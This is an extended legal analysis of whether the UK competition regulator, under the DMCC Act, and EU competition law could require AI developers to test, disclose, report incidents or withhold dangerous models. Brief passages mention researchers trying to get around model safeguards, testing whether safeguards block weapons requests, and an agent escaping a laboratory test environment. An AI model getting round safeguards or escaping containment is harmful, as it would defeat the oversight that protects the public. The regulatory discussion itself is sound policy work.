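In its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA also backed away from requiring Google, when complaints pointed to a problem, to investigate whether its own policies were harming UK markets and to publish a report. Google argued that this was the CMA's job, and the CMA agreed that it was better placed than Google to judge. This reasoning would be much weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a developer knows far more about its models than the CMA does. Even so, a developer's lawyers would cite the decision to oppose any duty to assess its own risks.

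The CMA can also obtain commitments without imposing a requirement. In February 2026 it proposed app-store commitments from Apple and Google that, as Kennedys' *The UK digital markets regime in action* explains, sat outside the Act's formal procedures for commitments. A developer could offer safety commitments in the same way, and they would not need to fit a permitted type of requirement. But the sanction for breaking them is that the CMA may impose a formal requirement instead, which is a weak threat if that requirement would be unlawful.

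### The six duties at the two gates

The table assumes that the CMA has designated a company for a general-purpose AI assistant.

| Duty | Section 19 objective | Section 20 type | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Trust and transparency: customers can see how the company manages the risks of the service | (2)(c), information | Lawful for the designated service, but the CMA could not use this type to set the framework's risk thresholds |
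| Publish evaluation results | Trust and transparency: clear for reliability, privacy and security; arguable for weapons-related results, which few users need | (2)(c), information | Lawful in part |
| Test for dangerous capabilities before release | Trust and transparency, but only if testing is a way to produce accurate information for users | None for testing itself; (2)(c) might support it indirectly | Doubtful alone; arguable as part of a duty to publish |
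| Give outside testers access | Fair dealing if the testers are users; trust and transparency if they check published claims | (3)(f), restrictions on use, for released products; none for unreleased models | Arguable after release; doubtful before it |
| Report serious incidents | Trust and transparency where the incident affects users | (2)(c) for notices to users; (2)(b) for passing complaints to the CMA | Lawful for incidents affecting users; doubtful for accidents inside the laboratory |
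| Withhold a model whose risk is too high | None where the people at risk are not dealing with the company as users | None; (3)(f) points the other way | Almost certainly unlawful |

Type (2)(c) is the most useful type for imposing safety duties. It has no closed list of topics, and the CMA has already used it to make Google give publishers figures on how people engage with their pages in AI answers and take reasonable steps to credit its sources clearly. The type can therefore cover information that a company has to compile, and even some features of the product. But the information has to be relevant, concern the designated activity and go to users, so a confidential report to AISI would not fit. The CMA could collect confidential information for itself through compliance reports or an information notice, which can include an order to perform a test.

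A duty to publish can require some testing, because a company cannot accurately report the results of a test it never ran. This argument weakens as the testing becomes more expensive. If the CMA ordered months of laboratory trials to produce one paragraph for users, it would struggle to argue that the purpose was to inform them.

Type (3)(f) offers a less obvious way to protect outside testers. AI companies often forbid users to try to get around a model's safeguards, and a researcher who does so may lose their account. The CMA could argue that such a rule restricts how people use the service, and order the company to make an exception for good-faith safety research. Researchers would then have secure access to the public product, but not to an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, which they need for the most serious tests. The CMA has also been cautious about outside scrutiny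 of Google. Several respondents wanted an independent audit when the publisher requirement began, but the CMA decided that Google's own plans and reports were enough, and kept the option of commissioning an expert report later.

### Users and everyone else

The Act's definition of a user covers both people and companies, and using a service includes interacting with it "directly or indirectly". The CMA relied on this definition to treat publishers as users of Google Search, although they supply the pages that other people look for. By the same reasoning, the users of an AI model would include a business that builds a product on it, and perhaps a shop whose website an AI agent visits. Almost every adult in Britain is also a potential user of a free assistant.

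The objectives protect people in their dealings with the company, so covering potential users does not solve the problem of catastrophic harm, even though nearly everyone a disaster would hurt is a potential user. Suppose a terrorist uses an assistant to help make a pathogen, and a woman who has never opened the assistant dies in the epidemic. She was a potential user, but the company did not treat her unfairly in any dealing with her or limit her choice of assistant, and no information about the product would have saved her.

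Safety duties about privacy, security and reliability fit the objectives much better than duties about weapons or loss of control. If an assistant leaks a man's bank details or gives him dangerous medical advice, he is a user harmed through his own use of the product, and better information might have led him to choose another. The CMA could still count protection from a wider disaster as an extra benefit, as it did with the social value of news, provided that the requirement also benefited users enough to justify its burden.

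### Models in development

Training a model for an assistant can count as part of the digital activity under section 3(1)(c), because the company does it for the purposes of the service. The CMA would still do best to include development in the designation from the start, since a conduct requirement has to concern the designated activity. It might define the activity as providing a general-purpose AI assistant "and developing the models that power it". Its publisher requirement for Google already uses similar wording, defining AI features in search to include "the models used to generate responses in them".

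Purely internal use is a harder case. A laboratory might keep its strongest model for its own researchers, who use it to write code and design the next assistant. Counsel for the CMA could argue that this work is for the purposes of the assistant, but that reasoning would cover almost everything the company does. Even if the Tribunal accepted the argument, the requirement would still have to help users, who rarely need information about a model they cannot use. An agent that escaped from the laboratory's test environment could do great damage without involving any user.

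### Withholding a model

No permitted type of conduct requirement covers an order to keep a model off the market. The CMA might try type (2)(a), by arguing that selling a dangerous product is not trading on fair and reasonable terms. But that type concerns the terms on which a company trades, and an order to withhold the model would stop the trade. The CMA might also try type (3)(c), if a rushed release would strengthen the company's power in another service. But that argument does not depend on the model being dangerous, since it would apply equally to a safe one.

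Type (3)(f) is a further obstacle to imposing safety duties. It lets the CMA stop a company from restricting whether people can use the designated service, and withholding a model is such a restriction. The list includes no equivalent power to make a company restrict access.

The nearest lawful substitute is a notice period. If a new model would materially change the assistant for its users, type (2)(d) would let the CMA require the company to explain the change some weeks before launch. Outsiders could use the time to raise objections, and AISI could use it for testing if the company agreed. The company could still release the model at the end of the period.

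### The improper-purpose rule

A requirement can fit a permitted type and still be unlawful if the CMA imposes it for the wrong reason. Under UK public law, a body must use a statutory discretion to promote the policy and objects of the statute that grants it. The leading case is *Padfield v Minister of Agriculture* (1968). Dairy farmers had complained about the prices that the Milk Marketing Board paid them, and the minister had the power to refer their complaint to a committee of investigation. He refused to refer it, partly because he might have had to act on the committee's findings. The House of Lords ruled that he could not use his discretion to frustrate Parliament's purpose in creating the complaints procedure.

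Later courts have applied the rule to powers whose wording looked wide enough to cover what the minister had done. In 1994 the High Court ruled against the Foreign Secretary for funding the Pergau dam in Malaysia from the aid budget, because the statute allowed aid for development and the project was economically unsound. In the *Palestine Solidarity Campaign* case (2020), a minister had the power to issue guidance on how local government pension funds should make investment decisions. The Supreme Court held, by three votes to two, that the minister could not use this power to stop the funds from joining boycotts that conflicted with British foreign policy.

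The digital markets part of the DMCC Act is about competition and the users of digital services, and the Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013 gives the CMA a general duty to seek to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. A requirement whose real aim was to prevent bioterrorism would be hard to reconcile with either statute.

In most real cases, the CMA would want both to inform users and to make AI safer. A court does not object to a welcome side effect. But in the 1980s a judge ruled against the Inner London Education Authority, which had used its power to publish information to run an advertising campaign. The campaign informed people, but the authority also wanted to turn them against the government's spending limits, and this aim had materially influenced its decision. In *Bowles* (1998), the House of Lords instead asked which purpose was dominant, a test the CMA would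 find easier to meet.

Either way, the CMA's internal papers would matter. Suppose the section 21 notice cited users' need for information, but a board paper recommended the requirement as a way to slow risky releases. The company's lawyers would ask the Tribunal to order disclosure of the paper, then build their case on it. The CMA would be safest starting from a problem users actually have, such as hospitals' inability to compare the security of AI assistants, and designing the requirement around that.

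### Review by the Tribunal

A company can challenge a conduct requirement in the Competition Appeal Tribunal, a specialist court on which lawyers sit with economists and other experts. The Tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it asks whether the CMA acted lawfully, fairly and rationally, and does not substitute the decision it would have preferred. But a company can appeal against fines on their merits.

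This standard helps the CMA with questions of judgement. For example, the Tribunal would be slow to disagree if the CMA had reasonable evidence that businesses would use evaluation results when choosing an assistant. But the Tribunal decides for itself what the Act means, including whether an order to test counts as "information" and whether a member of the public counts as a user. Most of the largest obstacles to safety duties are questions of law like these.

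The evidence needed to show that a requirement is proportionate depends on the duty it imposes. In *Tesco v Competition Commission* (2009), the Tribunal held that a regulator must investigate more deeply when its remedy is more intrusive or its effects are more uncertain. It ruled against the Competition Commission, one of the CMA's predecessors, for failing to properly consider the costs and effectiveness of a planning test for large supermarkets. A duty to publish an existing document would need modest evidence, while a duty to run new tests on every model would need much more, including evidence that the tests work.

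### A specimen requirement

A requirement to publish evaluation results might read as follows:

> (1) On the day the company puts a new or substantially changed model into the assistant for users in the UK, it must publish a clear summary of how the model performed in the company's evaluations. (2) The summary must cover: (a) how often the model gives false answers; (b) how well it protects users' data and resists attempts to turn it against them; and (c) whether it could seriously help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system, and what safeguards the company has added. (3) The summary must describe each test and its main limitations. (4) The company may leave out details that would help people misuse the model or would seriously damage its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why.

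The CMA would cite the trust and transparency objective and type (2)(c).

Its counsel would first argue from the text of the Act that the summary is information about the assistant, given to users so that they can decide whether and how to use it. A hospital choosing an assistant needs to know about false answers and data security. It also has reason to care about paragraph 2(c), because an employee might misuse the assistant and a developer that is careless about severe risks may be careless about ordinary ones. The burden would be small, since leading developers already run such tests and publish many of the results. Paragraph 4 adapts a safeguard from the publisher requirement, under which Google can leave out commercially harmful details if it informs the CMA. The CMA has also already made Google explain how it measures factuality, so treating an AI model's test methods as information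 for users would not be new.

Counsel for the company would concentrate on paragraph 2(c). The Act refers to the information that users "require", and people who want help writing letters do not choose an assistant by how much it knows about pathogens. The people who would act on this information are officials, researchers and possibly attackers. Counsel would therefore argue that the real purpose must be public safety, for which Parliament gave the CMA no power and ministers have repeatedly considered separate legislation. They would also quote the factuality decision, in which the CMA accepted that one company's scores are of little use without its rivals' scores. Finally, they would warn that a company required to publish whatever its tests find has a reason to test less.

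The CMA would probably win on paragraphs 2(a) and 2(b), but it would have to explain why it wanted scores it had not demanded from Google. It could reply that the factuality decision was based largely on publishers' needs, while users of an assistant rely directly on its answers. It could also specify tests whose results other developers already publish, so that users could compare them. The warning about testing less is valid, and the CMA would need to answer it by setting a minimum list of tests, which would make the requirement more onerous.

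The Tribunal might uphold or reject paragraph 2(c). The paragraph would be more likely to survive if the CMA had surveyed business customers and found that they would use the information. If the Tribunal rejected only that paragraph, the rest of the requirement could stand. But the whole requirement would be at risk if the CMA's papers showed that concern about weapons was the main reason for it, and that the other paragraphs were included to make it look legitimate.

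### What ministers and Parliament could change

Section 20(4) lets the Secretary of State modify the permitted types by regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers could use this power to propose new types, such as assessing a model's risks before release, giving a named public body access to the model, or reporting serious incidents to the CMA. This would help most with the duties on testing, outside access and incident reports, whose main weakness now is that no permitted type suits them.

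Ministers could not change the objectives by adding a new type of requirement, because section 20(4) allows amendments only to "this section" and the objectives are in section 19. If they added a type for delaying a model's release until it had passed certain tests, the CMA would still have to show that the delay was proportionate for the purposes of fair dealing, open choices or trust and transparency. It might be able to show this for an assistant that leaked its users' data, but it could not for a model that was dangerous only to people who did not use it.

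The regulations could also face a legal challenge. Courts narrowly interpret powers to amend an Act by regulations. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that the Lord Chancellor could not use such a power to add a residence test for legal aid, because the test did not serve the purpose of the parent Act. A new type of requirement about information or complaints would be fairly safe, but one about preventing catastrophes would face the same objection as a requirement that the CMA had imposed for an improper purpose. Ministers could use their strategic steer, a statement of priorities that the CMA considers when it chooses its work, to ask the CMA to give AI more attention, but the steer cannot add to the CMA's powers.

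Parliament could deal with the objectives in a short amending Act, which would need to do at least five things:

- add a public safety objective to section 19, protecting people in the UK from serious harm arising from a designated activity, whether or not they are users;
- let the CMA count benefits to the public as well as to consumers when it decides whether to impose a requirement;
- add permitted types to section 20 for testing, outside access, incident reports and delaying or withholding a model, and state that type (3)(f) does not override them;
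- state that an AI activity includes developing models and using them internally;
- require the CMA to take advice from AISI or another expert body before it imposes a safety requirement, and give that body a legal right to the information it needs.

The drafters would also have to adapt the countervailing benefits exemption in section 29, which weighs a breach's benefits to users against its harm to competition but not against its harm to public safety.

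These amendments would make all six duties possible for a designated company but would not bring more companies into the regime. To cover a developer without entrenched market power, Parliament would have to add a second route to designation in section 2, based on computing power or tested capabilities.

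## Could a competition authority order safety tests?

The CMA can already order a company to run a test on an AI model, even if the company does not have SMS. Section 69 of the DMCC Act grants this as an investigation power, so the thirteen permitted types of conduct requirement do not restrict it, but the result must be relevant to the CMA's digital markets work. The CMA could therefore order a test of whether an assistant favours its owner's products, but probably not of whether a model helps people make weapons, unless the CMA was checking something the company had told users.

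### What section 69 allows

Under section 69 of the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, the CMA can send an "information notice" demanding information that it considers relevant to a digital markets function. Information includes data, code, algorithms and explanations, wherever in the world the company stores them. The CMA can also demand information that does not exist yet, by requiring the company to:

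- obtain or generate it;
- collect or keep records that it would not otherwise collect or keep, such as logs of an assistant's answers;
- vary its usual conduct towards some or all users;
- "perform a specified demonstration or test".

This suits AI models because often nobody knows how a model will behave until someone runs it. The CMA can specify the test, so it could choose the questions and how often the company must repeat the test.

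Under the Act, the CMA can require a company to vary its conduct only in order to produce information, so it could not use this power to keep a model from all users on the grounds that it was dangerous. It could, for example, have a company withhold a new model from a sample of users for a month to compare them with everyone else.

### A test that qualifies and one that probably does not

The CMA's digital markets functions include designating companies and imposing and enforcing conduct requirements. Section 69 also covers deciding whether to use those functions, so the CMA can send a notice before it opens a case. The Tribunal would probably give the CMA some latitude in deciding what is relevant, but the CMA would still have to name a function that the test result would help it perform.

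Suppose the CMA designates Microsoft and wants to know whether Copilot favours Microsoft's products. It could order Microsoft to ask Copilot 2,000 times to choose between two video-calling services with equally good descriptions, with Microsoft's name on each description half the time. If the name made no difference, Copilot would pick the service labelled "Microsoft" in about half of the trials, so a rate of 70% would show that the name was affecting its choice. The test would qualify because the result would help the CMA decide whether to stop Microsoft favouring its own products, which the Act allows the CMA to do.

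If the CMA ordered a volunteer trial to measure whether a model helps people plan a biological attack, it would learn nothing about the developer's market power and little about how the company treats its users. The CMA would struggle to identify which of its functions it needed the result for.

The CMA would have a better case if the company had told users something about the risk. Suppose a conduct requirement obliges a company to publish accurate safety information, and the company says that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The CMA could order it to try 1,000 such requests in varied wording. If the claim were true, about ten would get through. If 30 did, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and the CMA would have evidence of a breach.

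The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in UK law, and tests like this would partly fill that gap. But they would only check whether what the company said was true, which would not make the model safer. If the company had truthfully reported that its safeguards blocked only 60% of requests, the CMA would have no breach to act on.

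### Companies without SMS

Under section 69 of *Part 1 Digital Markets*, as now in force, the CMA can give a notice to any "person", so OpenAI or Anthropic could receive one without being under investigation. For example, while the CMA considers whether rivals can compete with Copilot, it could order OpenAI to demonstrate which Microsoft files and features ChatGPT cannot use.

The CMA can generally order a foreign company to run tests only if the company belongs to a group that the CMA has designated or is investigating, or has a tie to the UK, such as carrying on business there. A Chinese laboratory that only posts a model online for anyone to download might not have such a tie.

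The CMA's other investigatory powers depend more heavily on a company's status:

| Power | Any company with a UK tie | Company under SMS investigation | Company with SMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order information or a test (section 69) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commission a report by a skilled person (section 79) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make the company name a responsible senior manager (section 70) | No | No | Yes |
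| Watch a test after the company has failed to comply (section 71) | No | No | Yes |
| Require compliance reports (section 84) | No | No | Yes, once it is subject to a conduct requirement or similar duty |

While the CMA is still deciding whether to designate Microsoft, it could commission a skilled person's report on Copilot, as long as the report was relevant to that decision.

### Making the results trustworthy

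A company that runs its own test has an interest in a good result. It might test a more cautious version of the model than the one it sells, or interpret ambiguous answers in its own favour. The CMA can supervise the test only if the company has already failed to comply with a notice or to help a skilled person.

A skilled person's report offers better protection. The CMA can appoint an outside expert and make the company pay, or tell the company to appoint one whom the CMA approves. The company must then give the expert whatever help they reasonably need, including access to staff, equipment and services. This duty covers information and services abroad, but not people or equipment there. An expert in London could therefore insist on remote access to a model running in an American data centre, but not on interviewing the engineers in California.

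This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to give outside testers access. It could cover an unreleased model if the CMA needed to know how the next version of an assistant would treat rival products. But the expert would be working on the CMA's question and could not look for dangerous capabilities out of general concern.

If a company fails to comply with a notice without a reasonable excuse, the CMA can fine it up to 1% of its worldwide turnover, and up to 5% of its daily turnover for each day the failure continues. For Alphabet, 1% of 2024 revenue would be $3.5 billion. A named senior manager who fails to prevent the breach can be fined up to £30,000, plus up to £15,000 a day. Knowingly or recklessly giving the CMA false information is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but the offence does not cover acts abroad by people who are neither UK nationals nor habitually resident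 in the UK.

A company subject to a conduct requirement must also make a senior manager responsible for compliance and report regularly to the CMA. The CMA can require extra information in these reports and order the company to publish them. If the requirement concerned evaluation results, the CMA could ask for the full scores and methods behind the published summary. Employees could also bring it information, because the Act extended legal protection to whistleblowers who go to the CMA about digital markets.

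### What the CMA could pass to AISI

AISI would be the natural body to interpret the results of a dangerous-capability test, but the CMA could not simply pass them to it. Part 9 of the Enterprise Act 2002 generally makes it a crime for a public authority to disclose information it has obtained about a business through its regulatory work. Section 109 of the DMCC Act applies this rule to the digital markets regime.

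There are several exceptions. The company can consent to the disclosure, which again leaves AISI relying on the company's goodwill. The CMA can also disclose information to help it perform its own functions, so it could ask AISI to design a test or explain the results. AISI could then pass the information on only with the CMA's agreement and for the same purpose.

Another exception lets the CMA share information to help a different body perform functions under the laws listed in Schedule 15 to the Enterprise Act. Section 109 added data protection and network security laws to that list, which makes it easier to share information with the Information Commissioner. The exception does not cover sharing with AISI, which has no statutory functions of its own. Ministers can add laws to the list, but Parliament would first have to give AISI a statutory function. The inspection clause that the government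 tabled in October 2026 might do so.

In an emergency, the CMA could also pass test results to the intelligence services, because the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008 lets anyone give them information to help them perform their functions. If a test of an assistant's accuracy produced workable instructions for a nerve agent, the CMA could tell MI5 or GCHQ. But it could not order tests to look for such things, because its testing power under section 69 would still cover only tests relevant to its own work.

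The CMA's formal links are mostly with other regulators. It belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum with the data protection, financial and communications regulators. The CMA says the forum wrote to ministers about personal AI agents on 16 November 2026. When the CMA opens an SMS investigation, the DMCC Act requires it to send the investigation notice to those three regulators, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, but not to AISI. The CMA and AISI do not appear to have published a formal agreement on sharing information or staff.

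### Who could run the tests?

AISI has the expertise that the CMA would need. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and notes that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its testing tools. AISI also works with the government's security bodies, and joined the National Cyber Security Centre in issuing the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

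AISI's legal position is much weaker. Ministers set it up inside a government department, without an Act of Parliament, so it relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this access has been under threat. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

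The previous government was content with this arrangement. *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) reports that the AI minister said in March that AISI needed no extra statutory powers because the government could regulate quickly if things went wrong. The clause tabled in October suggests that ministers have since become less confident.

The CMA has the opposite problem, with strong legal powers but little apparent expertise in dangerous capabilities. The data scientists and engineers in its data and technology unit study algorithms and large datasets. They could probably run the Copilot test described above, which needs careful design and statistics but no knowledge of weapons. A biological trial would also need virologists, secure facilities and people who could judge whether a volunteer's plan would work. The CMA does not appear to have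 such a team.

The CMA could borrow AISI's staff or appoint a specialist company as a skilled person. Money might not be the main difficulty, because the Act lets the CMA charge companies with SMS a levy to cover the cost of its digital markets work. But the levy could not pay for general safety research, and Google or Apple would object to paying for tests unrelated to their designations.

### The Commission's powers under the DMA

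The European Commission has similar powers under the DMA, except that the DMA has no express equivalent of the UK power to make a company perform a new test. Under Article 21, the Commission can demand access to a company's data and algorithms, information about its testing, and explanations of all three. It can bring outside experts and auditors to inspections under Article 23 and appoint them to monitor compliance under Article 26. It could ask for the results of a developer's existing safety tests, or have its experts examine a system, but only to carry out its duties under the DMA. It can fine a company up to 1% of worldwide turnover for withholding information, which is close to the UK fines.

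### The proposal to extend testing powers

In Britain, the CMA cannot use section 69 for ordinary competition cases or consumer law. This matters for AI because consumer law applies to companies of any size. When Meta launched its Muse agent in November 2026, the CMA said that suppliers must tell people about an agent's risks and limitations, and that the agent must work as described. Meta changed its terms after talking to the CMA. But if the CMA doubted what Meta told users about Muse, it could not use section 69 to order a test purely for a consumer-law case.

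The UK government's *Refining our competition regime* proposed to close this gap by giving the CMA stronger powers to investigate algorithms in its competition and consumer work. The consultation ran from 20 January to 31 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Business and Trade opened consultation on refining competition regime* (2026). The new powers would closely follow section 69. The CMA could make companies perform specified tests, change how they present a service to users, and generate information, including simulated outputs.

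In its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* response, the CMA supported the change but argued that the powers should extend beyond algorithms, since section 69 has no such limit. Broader powers could matter for an AI agent, whose safety also depends on its permissions, its warnings and the people who review its actions. The consumer group Which? also strongly supported the proposal.

Two think tanks objected. ITIF's *Comments to the UK Department for Business and Trade for Its Consultation* argued that these powers belong in a regime that sets rules in advance for companies with market power. In ordinary cases, it said, there may be no market failure to correct, and consumers would pay for the CMA's "tinkering". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) said the extension was internationally unprecedented, was out of proportion to any demonstrated need, and would put trade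 secrets at risk.

ITIF's distinction is less clear-cut than it sounds, because section 69 already covers companies without SMS. The reform would mainly change the purposes for which the CMA could order a test. The criminal penalties for unlawful disclosure partly address ICLE's concern about trade secrets. The objection about cost is stronger. Making a company alter a live service is a serious intrusion when nobody has shown that it broke the law, and a small developer would find it much harder to comply than Google would.

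The extension could be more useful for AI safety than the existing power. The CMA could test the safety claims that OpenAI or Anthropic make to British consumers without first proving that either has entrenched market power. It would still have to suspect a breach of competition or consumer law before investigating, so it probably could not test a dangerous model that its developer had described honestly.

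The government has not yet decided whether to go ahead. Keir Starmer's government ran the consultation, and at the end of October 2026, under his successor, officials were still analysing the responses.

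## What would EU competition rules allow?

The European Commission has less freedom than the CMA to impose safety duties through competition rules, and less reason to do so. None of the fixed duties in the Digital Markets Act (DMA) concerns dangerous capabilities. The general ban on abuse of dominance is more flexible, and in 2023 the EU's highest court allowed a competition authority to treat a breach of privacy law as evidence of abuse. A similar case about AI safety is possible but would be hard to win. Two other EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, already impose most of the six duties on some developers without requiring proof of market power.

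### A fixed list of duties

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets out the same duties for every gatekeeper in Articles 5 to 7. For example, a gatekeeper may not combine people's data from different services without their consent, or rank its own products above similar ones from other companies. It must let people uninstall apps and move their data elsewhere. The duties apply six months after the Commission lists a service, and the Commission does not have to justify each one for each company. But the Commission cannot write new duties itself, as the CMA can.

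The duties serve two aims, contestability and fairness. The European Commission describes contestability as other companies' ability to overcome barriers and challenge a gatekeeper on the merits of their products. Fairness means correcting an imbalance between the rights and obligations of businesses that depend on a gatekeeper. Neither aim matches the UK objective of trust and transparency, which supports most of the safety duties the CMA could probably impose.

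The Commission can adjust the duties, but only within limits. Under Article 8 it can open proceedings and, within six months, specify what a particular gatekeeper must do to comply with Article 6 or 7. Such a decision settles how the company performs a duty that already exists. In March 2025 the Commission used this power to tell Apple how to open up its platforms to other companies' products.

Under Article 12 the Commission can also update the duties by "delegated act", a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. It must first carry out a market investigation and find practices that are unfair or limit contestability in the same way as those the DMA already covers. The delegated act can extend a duty to another kind of core platform service, group of users or type of data, or add detail about how to comply.

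Article 12 also defines which practices are unfair or limit contestability. A practice is unfair if the gatekeeper takes a disproportionate advantage of its business users. It limits contestability if it can impede innovation and limit choice, either by raising lasting barriers to other companies or by denying them a key input. Releasing an untested model does not in itself meet either definition.

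The law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI* notes that the power to adopt delegated acts runs for five years from 1 November 2022. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the member states object. To add an entirely new duty, the Commission would have to propose an amendment to the DMA and get it through the full legislative process. British ministers, by contrast, can add new types of conduct requirement by regulations.

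### The six duties under the DMA

The DMA contains several transparency duties, but none would cover a safety framework. Gatekeepers must publish a summary of how they comply with Articles 5 to 7. They must also give the Commission an independently audited description of how they profile consumers, and publish an overview of it. A duty to produce an audited safety framework would be similar, but the Commission could not use delegated acts to extend the profiling duty in this way, because it is in Article 15 and delegated acts can extend only the duties in Articles 5 to 7.

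Article 6(8) is a slightly better starting point for a duty to share evaluation results. It requires gatekeepers to give advertisers and publishers the tools and data they need to check the performance of advertising themselves. The Commission might try to extend this duty to virtual assistants and the businesses that rely on them, so that a retailer could measure how often an assistant misstated its prices. But Article 6(8) is about verifying advertisements, and a court might well decide that a model's error rate was a new subject. Tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons would be much further from the text.

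Nothing in Articles 5 to 7 of the Digital Markets Act requires a gatekeeper to test a product for danger before release. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give other companies access to features of an operating system or virtual assistant, but only so that those companies' products can work with it. An outside tester who wanted to probe a model's safeguards would need a different legal right of access.

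Article 5(6) could help with serious incidents. It forbids a gatekeeper from stopping its users from reporting the gatekeeper's breaches of the law to a public authority. If a bank using a gatekeeper's assistant discovered that the gatekeeper had breached the AI Act, the gatekeeper could not use a confidentiality clause to stop the bank from reporting it. The Commission could apply this rule even to a company it designated before the company's position was entrenched, which is how it would most likely designate a young AI company. But the gatekeeper would not have to report anything itself, and the bank would not know about an accident inside the gatekeeper's laboratory.

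The Commission could not use the DMA to keep a dangerous model off the market. It can impose wider remedies on a gatekeeper that systematically breaks the rules, but only to make the company comply with the DMA. Systematic non-compliance normally means three non-compliance decisions in eight years. The DMA's provisions on security and public health relax gatekeepers' duties instead of adding to them.

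### Would it help to add generative AI?

In *AI and the EU Digital Markets Act* (2023), written before the Commission had designated its first gatekeepers, Yasar, Chong and colleagues argued that generative AI should become a core platform service. OpenAI was already selling access to its models so that other businesses could build products on them, much as an operating system supports apps. They expected greater computing power, an early lead and large stores of data from existing products to make a few developers gatekeepers. Users' questions and feedback would then improve the leading models further. They noted that the DMA would cover AI inside a gatekeeper's search engine but not a model that a company offered as a separate platform.

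They also showed that some existing duties would suit AI well. These duties would bar a developer from using data from the businesses that build on its model to compete with them, and from making them use its payment service. They are sensible protections for a start-up that depends on one model, but none would make the model safer. Even if the EU had accepted the whole proposal, the Commission would have needed new legislation for the six duties.

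The forecast has been only partly correct. The need for computing power still keeps most companies away from the frontier, but early leads have been less secure than the paper suggested. Anthropic, which the paper did not name among the leading companies, now trains some of the most capable models.

The Commission decided in April 2026 not to amend the DMA, and has been applying the existing duties to AI. In January it opened two proceedings to specify how Google must let other companies' AI services work with Android and share search data. It has also discussed with gatekeepers how the ban on combining personal data applies when they train AI models. It will consider whether to update duties for AI services, and says it may rely on ordinary competition law for new practices. All of this work concerns access, data and choice. The group of regulators that advises on the DMA covers telecoms,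 data protection, competition, consumer protection and media, but has no member responsible for AI safety.

### The Facebook case

Ordinary competition law has no fixed list of duties. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans the abuse of a dominant position, and the Commission and national authorities enforce it. An abuse may be exclusionary (shutting out rivals) or exploitative (imposing excessive prices or unfair terms on customers). A German case about Facebook is the best precedent for using this kind of law to protect something other than price.

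In February 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ruled that Facebook (now Meta) had abused its dominance of social networks in Germany. The authority put Facebook's share of daily users at more than 95% (Bundeskartellamt, 2019). People could join Facebook only if they let the company collect data about them on Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites and apps, and add it to their Facebook accounts. A web page with a "Like" button sent data to Facebook as soon as the page opened, even if the visitor never clicked the button.

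The authority ordered Facebook to stop combining the data without voluntary consent, and forbade it to exclude people who refused. Because the service was free, the authority based its theory of harm on people's loss of control over their data, rather than on a high price. It argued that they had lost this control because they had no other social network to go to. It judged whether the terms were unfair against the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It also argued that the terms helped to protect Facebook from competition, because rivals could not gather as much data.

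Facebook appealed, and in August 2019 the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf suspended the order. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *German Federal Court of Justice Provisionally Finds Facebook’s Data Collection Practices Abusive* (2020) explains that the court made two main criticisms of the exploitation theory. The authority had not shown what terms Facebook would have offered in a competitive market, or that Facebook's market power was what enabled it to use unlawful terms, a link lawyers call "strict causality".

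The Federal Court of Justice reversed the suspension in June 2020 without relying on the GDPR. It reasoned that many people wanted to share less data, that competing networks would have offered them that option, and that Facebook had abused its position by giving them no choice. It also found that the extra data made it harder for rivals to enter the market. For that kind of harm, the authority needed to show only that the conduct strengthened Facebook's power. The ruling was interim, and Cleary Gottlieb noted that it left the causality question for exploitative abuse unclear.

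The Düsseldorf court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, whether a competition authority could find that a company had broken the GDPR. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that an authority could, if the finding was necessary to establish an abuse of dominance. It said a GDPR breach could be a "vital clue" to whether a dominant company was competing by normal methods. It reasoned that personal data had become an important part of competition between digital companies, so a competition authority that had to ignore privacy law would be ignoring how those companies compete.

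Under the Court's ruling, the Bundeskartellamt could use the GDPR breach as evidence of abuse and order the company to end the abuse, but it could not enforce the GDPR for its own sake. It also had to cooperate with the data protection authorities. If one of them, or the Court, had already ruled on the same or similar conduct, the Bundeskartellamt could not contradict that ruling, though it could draw its own conclusions about competition. If there was no ruling, it had to consult them, and could continue if they did not object or did not reply within a reasonable time. The Bundeskartellamt appeared to have met this requirement, because it had contacted three data protection authorities before issuing its order and none had objected.

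The ruling also dealt with consent. According to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a summary by the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), people can validly consent to a dominant company's terms, but the company's dominance is an important reason to doubt that they consented freely. The company has to prove that they did.

Meta and the Bundeskartellamt settled in October 2024. According to the authority's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024), Meta agreed to let people keep their Facebook and Instagram data separate, to let them refuse to have data from other websites and apps added, and to give them clearer notices. It may still combine data temporarily for security purposes. Meta withdrew its appeal, which made the 2019 order final more than five and a half years after the authority issued it. The authority did not say that all its concerns were resolved, and said that others now had better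 tools. One of those tools was the DMA's ban on combining personal data without consent, which was based partly on this case.

### Could the same argument work for AI safety?

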